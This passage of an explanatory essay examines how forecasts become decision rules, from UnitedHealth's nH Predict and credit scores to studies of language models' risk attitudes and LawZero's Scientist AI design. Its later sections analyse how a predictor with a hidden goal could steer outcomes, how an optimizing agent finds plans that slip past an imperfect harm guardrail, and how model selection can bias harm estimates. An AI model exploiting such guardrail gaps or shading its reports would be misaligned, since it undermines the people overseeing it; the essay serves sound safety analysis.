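The same month, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, seeking to represent other members as well. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, ended payment for care that patients still needed, and kept using the software while knowing that it was often wrong.

The plaintiffs' best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that they say were reversed, and it doesn't measure how often the forecasts were wrong. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If so, about two of every 1,000 denials would be appealed, and nobody would review the other 998. Those may have been better justified, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Or they may have been just as bad, because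 many patients were too ill or tired to appeal. The reversal rate is a good reason to examine the unappealed denials, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. It says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and it calls the lawsuit meritless.

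In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and its duty of good faith. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could examine whether they did. The judge did not find that software had made the decisions, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The case then moved on to the exchange of evidence.

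In February 2024, Medicare's federal regulator told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but that they can't end care based on the prediction alone and must look at the patient's actual condition. These duties fall on the insurer that acts on the prediction, whereas the CJEU placed duties on the company that makes it.

### How a target becomes a threshold

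If STAT's account is right, the staff target worked as a decision rule, regardless of UnitedHealth's written policy. If the insurer must set an end date in advance, it should stop paying when the chance that the patient still needs care falls to $C/(B+C)$, where $B$ is the harm of withholding a needed day of care and $C$ is the cost of an unneeded one.

Suppose again that the forecast is 17 days and that needs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 days:

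| Withholding a needed day, compared with paying for an unneeded one | Stop when the chance of still needing care is | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Day 17 |
| Twice as bad | 33% | About day 20 |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | Day 22 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | About day 25 |

Ending every stay on day 17 implies that keeping a patient too long is as bad as discharging one too early. Most people would probably disagree, since the first error wastes money and the second may send home someone who can't yet walk. The managers who set the target may never have considered how much worse one error is than the other, because a target of staying close to the forecast sounds like a demand for accuracy.

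An insurer also doesn't need to fix the date in advance. By day 17, a therapist can see whether the patient walks safely, which is much better evidence than a forecast made before the stay began. Staff can't act on this evidence if they are held to the original forecast.

In lending, habit could have the same effect without any target. A bank employee may be blamed for approving someone with a low score who then defaults, but will never hear about a rejected applicant who would have repaid. Following the score is therefore the safe choice, even when other facts suggest approving the loan. The cut-off becomes the whole rule, although the bank may have meant it as a starting point and nobody decided to ignore the other facts.

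In both cases, following the prediction also hides its errors. If case managers end stays on the predicted date, the forecasts will look accurate in the records. If banks refuse everyone with a low score, nobody learns how many of those people would have repaid, just as courts can't see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A company that checks the predictor against these records may conclude that its staff were right to trust it.

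### Evidence against this reading

The evidence that lenders defer to SCHUFA is weaker than the ruling may suggest. The CJEU took the finding about refusals from the Wiesbaden court and didn't measure refusals itself. Even if banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, they may have set the cut-off carefully, using their own profits and losses. The score would still decide most applications, but the bank would have chosen the trade-off rather than deferred thoughtlessly. Records of how banks derived their cut-offs would help to answer the question, as would evidence that the cut-offs differ between products and change with losses or interest rates. It would also count against deference if employees often approved people below the cut-off for reasons that the score leaves out, and those people repaid about as often as the employees expected.

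The most useful evidence about nH Predict would be what happened to patients who needed more care than it predicted. UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide would be believable if the company regularly paid for these patients' extra days and case managers who recommended this suffered no consequences. It would also be more believable if the company's doctors often disagreed with the forecast, or if the target applied only to large groups of patients. A high rate of agreement between stays and forecasts would prove little on its own, because it could result from accurate forecasts or from staff enforcing them.

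The documents could also show that executives did choose the trade-off, having calculated how much money a 1% target would save and accepted the harm to patients who needed longer care. The target would then be a deliberate rule that the company didn't disclose, and pointing out the implied ratio would tell the executives nothing new.

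## Language models asked to choose under uncertainty

A staff target like the one STAT reported at naviHealth can turn a forecast into a decision rule, but a language model can recommend an action without anyone setting a target or rule. A person might paste a forecast into a chatbot and ask whether to act on it, or a program might send probabilities to a model and carry out its recommendation. Even if the request doesn't specify how much each outcome matters, the recommendation implies a trade-off between outcomes.

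### DeLLMa

One way to make the trade-off visible is to have the model build a utility function before it recommends anything. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, described an early method for doing this. Suppose a farmer wants to know which fruit to plant to earn the most next year. The method has four steps:

1. The language model lists unknowns that could affect the goal, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each. A "state" is one combination of these values.
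2. The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts the words to probabilities and draws a sample of states, treating the unknowns as independent.
3. The software pairs each fruit with the sampled states, and the model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal. A standard statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the rankings into utilities by giving higher scores to pairs that win more comparisons.
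4. The software averages the utilities for each fruit and returns the one with the highest average. The language model has no part in this step.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 choices among up to seven fruits, using a US government report from 2021 and checking the answers against the next year's prices and yields. The best version, running on GPT-4, picked the highest-earning fruit 73% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, picked it 33% of the time when asked directly. On a similar test with stocks, the figures were 64% and 35%.

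The utilities come almost entirely from the language model, because the farmer supplies only a goal. To check the rankings, Liu and colleagues compared them with their own judgements. They agreed with GPT-4 on 70% of pairs and with each other on 78%. The method's accuracy also seems to come mostly from the rankings. In a smaller test with GPT-4, replacing the forecasts with equal probabilities reduced accuracy only from 60% to 58%.

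These tests can't show whether the method suits a farmer's attitude to risk. The main score treats only the fruit that earned the most that year as correct, so a safe crop that came a close second counted as wrong.

Ranking outcomes also loses information about how far apart they are. Suppose one crop earns 60 for certain and another earns either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The averages are 60 and 50, so a farmer who cares only about average income should plant the first. But a ranking records only that 100 beats 60 and 60 beats 0. If the fitted utilities were evenly spaced, at 0, 1 and 2, the two crops would tie. Finding out how much risk someone will accept requires having them choose between risky options, which is not part of DeLLMa's method.

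*GUIDE* (Generative Utility Inference and Decision Engine, 2026) cites DeLLMa and several papers on using language models to ask people about their preferences. Other researchers have measured the trade-offs models make when nobody tells them which to make.

### Default attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), but no information about the investor's needs or risk tolerance. The model had to answer with a single letter.

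The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices. If $\mu$ is the expected return in percent and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a portfolio's score is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

When $\beta$ is zero, only the average return affects the choice. The higher $\beta$ is, the more return a model gives up to avoid variation. All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of $\beta$ ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B).

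That difference is large enough to reverse the advice. Suppose a customer has $10,000 to invest for a year. A steady portfolio will either gain 16% or lose 4%, with equal chances, for an average gain of 6%. A volatile one will either gain 40% or lose 20%, also with equal chances, for an average gain of 10%. The standard deviations are 10% and 30%. The two portfolios get the same score when $\beta$ is about 0.0046:

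| Risk aversion ($\beta$) | Score of steady portfolio | Score of volatile portfolio | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average return only) | 6.0 | 10.0 | Volatile |
| 0.0031 (Qwen 3, 8B) | 5.6 | 6.9 | Volatile |
| 0.007 (GPT-4o) | 5.0 | 3.0 | Steady |
| 0.0114 (Ministral 3, 8B) | 4.4 | −1.4 | Steady |

GPT-4o's attitude costs the customer $400 on average but reduces the loss in a bad year from $2,000 to $400. Someone saving for next year's rent would probably want that, but someone investing a small part of their wealth might not. Both attitudes are reasonable, and every row of the table uses the same odds.

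The scores describe tendencies, because models choose partly at random. At the settings used in the study, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would pick the volatile portfolio about 60% of the time and GPT-4o would pick the steady one about two-thirds of the time. A customer who asked the same model twice could easily get a different answer each time.

### Wording, reasoning and further training

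Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same options in a compact layout, Ministral 3's $\beta$ fell from 0.0114, the highest of the twelve, to 0.0043. In the example above, the model would go from picking the steady portfolio about 64% of the time to picking each portfolio about equally often. Google's Gemma 4 was much more stable, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings, but the break-even point in the example lies within that range.

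The order of the options also affected the answers. The researchers showed seven of the models each pair of portfolios twice, swapping their positions the second time. When one portfolio was better in every way, all seven models chose it both times. When choosing meant trading return against risk, they picked the same position both times in 14% of cases, and so switched portfolios.

When four small models reasoned before answering, their attitudes shifted in different directions, with $\beta$ falling by more than 40% in two of them and rising by about a quarter in the other two.

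Further training gave much more control. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a $\beta$ of either 0.0001 or 0.0045. On portfolios the models hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. A company could therefore set its model's attitude to risk quite precisely without telling customers, who would have to run a similar experiment to find out.

A language model may not give suitable advice even when it has a description of the customer. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked the models to predict each person's choices in lottery tasks. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made. For Nanjing and Hong Kong, predictions made in Chinese were less accurate than those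 made in English. It is hard to tell from demographic details how much risk a particular person will accept, so a model given only those details has to guess.

An expected return and a standard deviation don't fully determine the odds. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a model might therefore choose cautiously because it overestimates the chance of a crash, which would be an error of belief. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) rules this out with prompts that state the chance of every payoff. In one, the model must say how much of $100 it would pay for a gamble with given chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. If the chances are 50%, 20% and 30%, the gamble is worth $60 on average, so an answer of $45 would indicate risk aversion, provided the model does the arithmetic correctly.

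A fitted utility function can also be a poor summary of what a model does. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends checking that the function predicts the model's choices before drawing conclusions from it. Buchanan and Foster's formula passes this check for the seven models whose internal scores they could read, explaining 89% to 98% of the variation. For the other five, they had only the models' answers and used a different measure of fit, which varied widely. The fit was lowest for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so that model's $\beta$ is less reliable.

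### Stated values and actual choices

A simpler approach would be to ask the model what trade-off it is making. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer would be accurate. The researchers gave four models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or a crying infant. In separate conversations, each model gave a probability of disease and decided whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. The researchers also asked each model how bad it considered a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral.

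When the possible actions are to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer, two probability thresholds separate them. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and a deferral has a loss of 0.4. At a probability of disease $p$, diagnosing has an expected loss of $1-p$ and ruling out has an expected loss of $4p$. The best choice is therefore to rule out the disease below 10%, diagnose it above 60% and defer in between. If the loss from a deferral is only 0.05, the range for deferring widens to between 1.25% and 95%, which covers nearly every patient.

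The table shows how often each model's decisions matched what its own probabilities and costs recommended. The last column uses the costs that best fit the model's decisions:

| Model | Using the costs it reported | Using costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

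The inferred costs were bound to match the decisions better than the reported costs did, because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. But the reported costs also predicted the decisions poorly in their own right. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they were correct less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. All four models' reported costs overstated how much more weight their decisions gave to a miss than to a false alarm. The high figures in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because some models deferred in almost every case, which is easy to predict.

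Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. Even GPT-5 with high reasoning moved its decisions the wrong way in an eighth of the settings.

More surprisingly, when Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of disease to the prompt, or even the model's own earlier estimate, the models became more decisive, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Anyone who connects a calibrated predictor to a language model should test the two together, because the model may behave quite differently when the prompt includes the predictor's number, even if that number only repeats the model's own estimate.

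Newer models seem better at following a rule they are given. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on three kinds of problem: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. It described the same decision rule in three ways. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability is above 33%, that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet which wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. All three imply the same threshold for anyone who maximises the average payoff.

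GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its thresholds changed little with the wording. Weaker models' thresholds varied more with the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect risk aversion rather than a mistake. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting their other answers as all the remaining answers combined.

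This helps people who have a decision rule and want a model to apply it, but not people without one, because even a model that follows instructions perfectly has to use some default when it isn't given a rule.

Consistent answers to one type of question don't guarantee a consistent decision rule either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, on topics such as animals and government policies, and these rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices on average. But a model that ranks outcomes consistently can still make decisions that don't fit the values it reports, as the models in the medical study did.

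### Limits of these measurements

The models in these experiments invested no money and treated no patients, so their answers may differ from what they would do as agents with access to a bank account. Buchanan and Foster asked only about portfolios, and people's attitudes to risk vary with the kind of decision. Apart from the small test with reasoning, their results come from immediate, one-letter answers and may not hold for models that reason first.

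The results also go out of date quickly. The portfolio study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, nearly two years before the experiment. A company that tested a model and was happy with its default would need to repeat the test after every update, using the exact prompt its software sends. Otherwise its decision rule could change without anyone intending it, as nearly happened when a new heart-risk calculator was introduced and the statin threshold stayed the same.

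A default also applies to everyone who uses the model, but it suits only some of them, like the yes-or-no rain forecasts that Richardson studied. A popular model that recommends portfolios without asking about the customer could push many investors towards similar choices at once.

### Letting the model propose and a person correct

These problems are a reason not to let a model choose the trade-off unsupervised, but a model could still help a person choose one. Most people would struggle to write a utility function, and many would find it easier to criticise a draft. A model can quickly list outcomes the person hadn't considered and suggest a value for each. Software can then show what the draft implies. In the portfolio example, it could show that a $\beta$ of 0.007 means giving up an average of $400 to limit the loss in a bad year to $400 instead of $2,000. A customer who wouldn't make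 that trade can ask for a lower number without knowing what $\beta$ is.

The software should also check the corrected function against choices the person hasn't yet made. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes such a check. After fitting a utility function to each participant's answers, the researchers compared its predictions with the participant's answers to 10 more randomly chosen questions. They also tested combining the function with a language model. The function made the prediction when it gave two options clearly different utilities. When the utilities were close, the language model made the prediction, using the function and the participant's earlier answers and explanations.

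Once the person has approved the values, ordinary software should calculate the decision, as in DeLLMa's last step. Otherwise, the model may act on different values from the ones it reported, as the medical study shows. If the model only drafts the values, the person can correct them and be sure that the calculation uses the corrected version.

The main objection is that people may accept the draft without much thought. The model would then have chosen the trade-off, and the person's approval would only make that choice look deliberate. Asking people to make a few choices before they see the draft would help. Someone who picks the steady portfolio in the example has a $\beta$ above 0.0046, if the formula describes them well, and two or three similar questions would narrow the range. The software could then point out where the draft conflicts with the person's earlier choices.

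Another objection is that an agent making hundreds of small purchases can't consult its owner about each one. The owner could approve one utility function for all routine purchases, along with a spending limit above which the agent has to ask.

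## Whether keeping values out of the predictor makes a system safer

An agent that acts on a utility function its owner has approved keeps the owner's values separate from its forecasts. The Scientist AI relies on the same separation, which LawZero claims makes AI safer. Philosophers of science debated a human version of this claim in the 1950s, when they asked whether scientists can report the evidence and leave the value judgements to others.

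### Rudner and Jeffrey

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep values out of the decision to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether it is probable enough to accept, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Accepting that the drug is safe requires much stronger evidence because an error could kill people.

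The threshold formula gives the same result. If wrongly accepting the claim that the drug is safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept that claim only if its probability is above 99.9%. If wrongly accepting the buckles is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold is 90%.

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they thought that level of confidence was high enough, and whether they had ever consciously considered how sure they needed to be.

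Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he argued, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine, probably free of active virus, that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that it is safe is 98%, and the doctor needs 99.9% but the vet only 90%. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may give children a vaccine that is too risky for them. If the scientist applies the doctor's stricter standard and rejects the batch, the monkeys miss out on a vaccine that is safe enough for them. If the scientist reports 98% instead, the doctor can decline the batch and the vet can use it. Richardson's comparison of yes-or-no rain forecasts with probability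 forecasts supports the same conclusion.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, which requires another value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that these difficulties "may be fatal" to it, though he thought they couldn't make Rudner's account of science correct.

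A neural network avoids part of this problem because it can calculate and output 98% without anyone deciding whether the evidence for that number is good enough. But its developers have to decide when it is accurate enough to release, and that depends on how people will use it. An error of half a percentage point makes no difference to the vet, but it is five times the maximum risk the doctor will accept.

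Developers also choose the network's starting assumptions. Jeffrey mentions a theory by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in which the probability of a hypothesis follows from the evidence by logic alone once someone has chosen a formula. Carnap called that choice a practical decision. Developers of the Scientist AI must similarly choose a prior, which sets how probable each theory is before the AI sees any data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad and neutral prior, for example one that favours theories with shorter descriptions. They acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that even a perfect predictor would steer people towards harm, and their safety argument assumes that nobody has done this.

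### Advisers who have to simplify

Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, hoping to keep values out of at least the justification, which they reserved for reason and evidence alone. Rudner's argument is about justification, so it threatens the part of science they most wanted to protect.

Even if Jeffrey is right about scientists in general, those who advise governments may be unable to do as he suggests. Steele revives Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by considering how scientists must communicate their results. Climate assessments, for example, use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of severe coastal flooding is about 90% but can't tell whether it is slightly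 higher or lower. If "very likely" would lead the government to build a sea wall, choosing between the terms means deciding whether it is worse to build the wall needlessly or to leave people unprotected.

Defenders of value-free advice reply that the adviser can avoid this choice by reporting the uncertainty in full, for example as a chance between 87% and 92%. This is easier for a machine, which doesn't need a short list of approved words. But a minister with ten minutes to read the report will still want a summary, and whoever writes it will have to make the same choice.

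Designers also judge which errors are worse before anyone calculates a probability. LawZero plans to sort its training data into facts and claims. A direct measurement goes in as a fact, but most text goes in only as a record that somebody said something. Recording a false claim as a fact would mislead the predictor, while recording a true one as hearsay would lose some information. By making hearsay the default, the designers have decided that misleading the predictor is worse. This decision is sensible and doesn't favour any particular outcome in the world.

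Fornasiere and colleagues describe human science as "rightly situated", meaning that people's interests shape it and that this is part of acting responsibly. They propose a neutral machine because they aren't sure AI can handle the same responsibility, and they don't want human scientists to imitate that machine.

### LawZero's case for separation

LawZero illustrates the danger of a predictor with a stake in being right using the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. An easy way to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. An AI rewarded when its forecasts come true could similarly learn to cause the outcomes it predicts.

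LawZero's remedy is never to reward the predictor for what its answers cause. Training uses only a fixed dataset, so it can't favour a version of the predictor because that version's answers led to better results.

Keeping values out of the predictor should prevent it from choosing forecasts that serve a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Within limits, the chance of an increase that the predictor announces becomes the true chance, so many different forecasts would be accurate. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore steer the number to 5 without ever being wrong, by announcing a high chance of an increase whenever the number was below 5 and a low chance whenever it was above.

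A predictor with no stake in the result should treat up and down as mirror images, because nothing in the setup distinguishes them. If it announces a 70% chance of moving up from −3, it must announce a 30% chance of moving up from +3. At zero it must announce 50%. It therefore can't steer the number to 5, which would require pushing it up from both −3 and +3. But it can still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

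This protection therefore works only for outcomes that have an equally probable counterpart, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how often real outcomes have one. They require this symmetry of the training process but not of every predictor it produces, since an imperfect predictor may make lopsided errors. They also say the requirement is hard to check by looking at a system's answers.

Keeping values outside the predictor should also make them easier to find and change, because the scaffold has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. A hospital that had underestimated the harm of a computer outage could change one number and leave the predictor alone. If engineers had trained an AI to give answers that hospital managers liked, the managers' attitude to outages would be spread across the network's parameters, where nobody could easily read it. Rudner would probably have approved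 of LawZero's approach, because he thought scientists who ignored their value judgements would make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and that being objective meant stating them precisely.

The separation also means people don't have to trust every part of the system. In Fornasiere and colleagues' design, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor estimates how probable they are. A misleading argument does little damage if the predictor rates it correctly. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

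The predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it doesn't care about the principle, and LawZero concedes that it is not "a saint". LawZero calls this disinterest "a feature rather than a bug", because a predictor that cared about outcomes would have a reason to distort its answers. If the training works as planned, this is a good argument for trusting the predictor's answers. But the safety of the whole system also depends on the goals people give the software around it.

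### Who supplies the goal

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that planning software still needs a standard for what makes a plan good. He also doubted that people could check a complicated plan by reading a summary, because the software would have to know which side effects they cared about to include them in the summary.

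Even a route planner needs a standard for ranking routes. If its designers chose travel time, it will send a driver over an icy mountain road to save ten minutes, even if the driver would happily take the slower route, unless the software has a setting for this or the driver notices the problem on the map.

LawZero's design partly addresses Yudkowsky's argument, because the person who gives the scaffold its goal can ask the predictor about any side effect of the plan and get an honest probability. But they have to think of the side effect first. They could ask whether the plan would do any harm, but the answer would depend on what "harm" means.

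The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would turn tool AIs into agents, because an AI that acts for itself is more useful and can learn faster by choosing its own experiments. Bengio and colleagues allow for agents by putting the agency in the scaffold around the predictor. The predictor can learn from records of past experiments, but training it on feedback from its own actions would bring back the incentive to influence events.

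Keeping values out of the predictor may slow discovery. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to tell them apart. A competitor whose AI ran the experiment might learn the answer sooner. With the Scientist AI, a person has to decide that the answer is worth finding, then either run the experiment or give the scaffold the goal of finding it.

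### Whether the problem has only moved

Critics can object that LawZero has moved the hard part of AI safety from the predictor to the guardrail without solving it. Nobody knows how to describe what people value well enough for a powerful system to pursue it safely. The predictor doesn't need such a description, but the guardrail needs one of what people want to avoid, which may be just as hard to write.

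Bengio and colleagues nearly make this objection themselves. They write that identifying the right harm event in a way that can "stand up to optimization pressure" would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". A description comes under optimisation pressure when someone or something searches through many options for one that satisfies it. The search tends to find cases where the description is wrong.

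LawZero replies that its description of harm doesn't have to be perfect, because the description affects only the guardrail and LawZero's analysis of the system. An agent penalized in training for causing the harm event would have a reason to find harmful methods that the description left out. LawZero's training doesn't reward the predictor for avoiding the harm event, so it doesn't push the predictor to look for these gaps.

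This is a good reply as far as training is concerned, but pressure can also come from whoever uses the predictor. Suppose the guardrail's description of harm covers 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who makes one dangerous request without knowing where the gaps are has a 1% chance of getting an answer. The imperfect description works well here, but much less well against someone who keeps trying different requests. If each has a separate 1% chance of getting through, the risks add up quickly:

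| Dangerous requests tried | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

An AI agent can search even more effectively, because it can compare the plans that pass. Suppose an agent comes up with 1,000 plans for raising a company's profits, 100 of them dangerous, and the guardrail blocks 99 of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones. If the agent chooses at random among the 901 plans that pass, it has about a 0.1% chance of picking the dangerous one. But if dangerous plans are the most profitable, as in the exploding-bandit simulation, an agent that always picks the most profitable plan will choose the dangerous one every time, even though the guardrail blocks the same share of dangerous plans.

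Better predictions wouldn't fix a gap in the description of harm. Suppose the designers define harm as a hospital permanently losing patients' records, and forget about privacy. An agent told to cut storage costs proposes moving the records to a free public website with reliable backups. The predictor correctly estimates almost no chance of permanent loss, so the guardrail approves the plan. A stricter threshold wouldn't help because the predicted harm is close to zero. The predictor can consider several readings of a vague description, but no reasonable reading of "permanently losing" includes publishing the records.

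Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work, so their claim that an imperfect description is good enough doesn't apply to those agents.

LawZero's approach probably still makes the problem smaller. A powerful agent's goal has to account for everything the agent might sacrifice to achieve it, whereas a guardrail can concentrate on severe harms, which people agree about more than they agree about what a good future looks like. Designers can also add privacy to the definition of the harm event after they notice it is missing, but that doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

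Designers could also limit the agent's search. They could require the agent to stop and wait for a person after the guardrail has blocked several dangerous plans, because each further attempt is another chance to find a gap. They could also have the agent choose at random among the plans that pass the guardrail and are profitable enough, which would sacrifice some profit but greatly reduce the risk in the example. These limits would make an imperfect description safer to use, but someone would have to decide how much profit to give up.

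### How the rule affects the predictor

A decision rule outside the predictor can still influence its answers, because people use the rule when deciding what to train the predictor on and which version to keep.

Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training questions to be about the harm event, so that the predictor is trained on the kind of query the guardrail will send it. The description of harm therefore affects the predictor as well as the guardrail. A predictor with limited training will probably be less accurate about harms the designers left out. If the hospital later adds privacy to the harm event, the guardrail can query the predictor about it immediately, but the predictor may need more training before its answers are reliable. Changing the values would then take more work than changing one number in the scaffold.

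Asking more questions about an event doesn't by itself bias the answers, but penalising one kind of error more heavily does. Let $p$ be how often the event really happens and $q$ the probability that the predictor reports. With a standard training penalty, if designers count each case in which the event happened $w$ times, the average penalty is

$$-w\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is smallest when

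$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $w$ is 1, the best answer is the true frequency. If $w$ is 2, as for the classifier described earlier, the reported odds are twice the true odds, so a true frequency of 5% is reported as 9.5%. If the designers instead double the weight on every case, whether or not the event happened, both parts of the penalty double and the best answer is still 5%.

This bias makes a guardrail with a fixed cut-off stricter, but it would cancel out in LawZero's release rule, which compares two log-odds. Doubling the odds of harm adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the difference between them stays the same.

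Someone who wants approval distorts probabilities in a way that is much harder to detect. Suppose a risk analyst earns a bonus for every project that goes ahead, and a project can go ahead only if its chance of causing serious harm is below 5%. If the analyst thinks the chance is 1%, the analyst has no reason to lie. If the chance is 40%, only a large lie would get the project approved. But if it is 6%, reporting 4.9% is enough.

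If the analyst does this for 50 projects, the expected number of harmful outcomes is about 2.5 according to the reported risks and 3 according to the true risks. That difference is too small to detect from the record, even though the rule should have blocked all 50 projects.

Rewarding the analyst for accuracy as well might not help. Squared error, a common way to score forecasts, penalizes a distortion on average by the square of its size. Reporting 4.9% instead of 6% adds a penalty of about 0.00012, while reporting 4.9% instead of 40% adds about 0.12, or a thousand times as much. Near the threshold, even a small bonus for approval could therefore outweigh the reward for accuracy.

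LawZero's training is meant not to reward the predictor for getting proposals approved, so the predictor would have no incentive to report 4.9% when its estimate is 6%. Moving the threshold into separate software wouldn't be enough to remove that incentive, because an AI trained to get its proposals approved could infer the threshold from which ones succeeded, even if it never saw the code.

The company running the system could bring the bonus back unintentionally. Suppose its engineers train ten predictors that are about equally accurate, and its managers keep the one whose guardrail blocks the fewest customer requests. They will tend to choose a predictor that underestimates harm near the threshold, although nobody trained it to do so. Bengio and colleagues prevent this by requiring developers to choose between versions using only the fixed data. A company losing customers to a less cautious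 competitor would be tempted to ignore this requirement, and the resulting bias could be as hard to detect as the analyst's.
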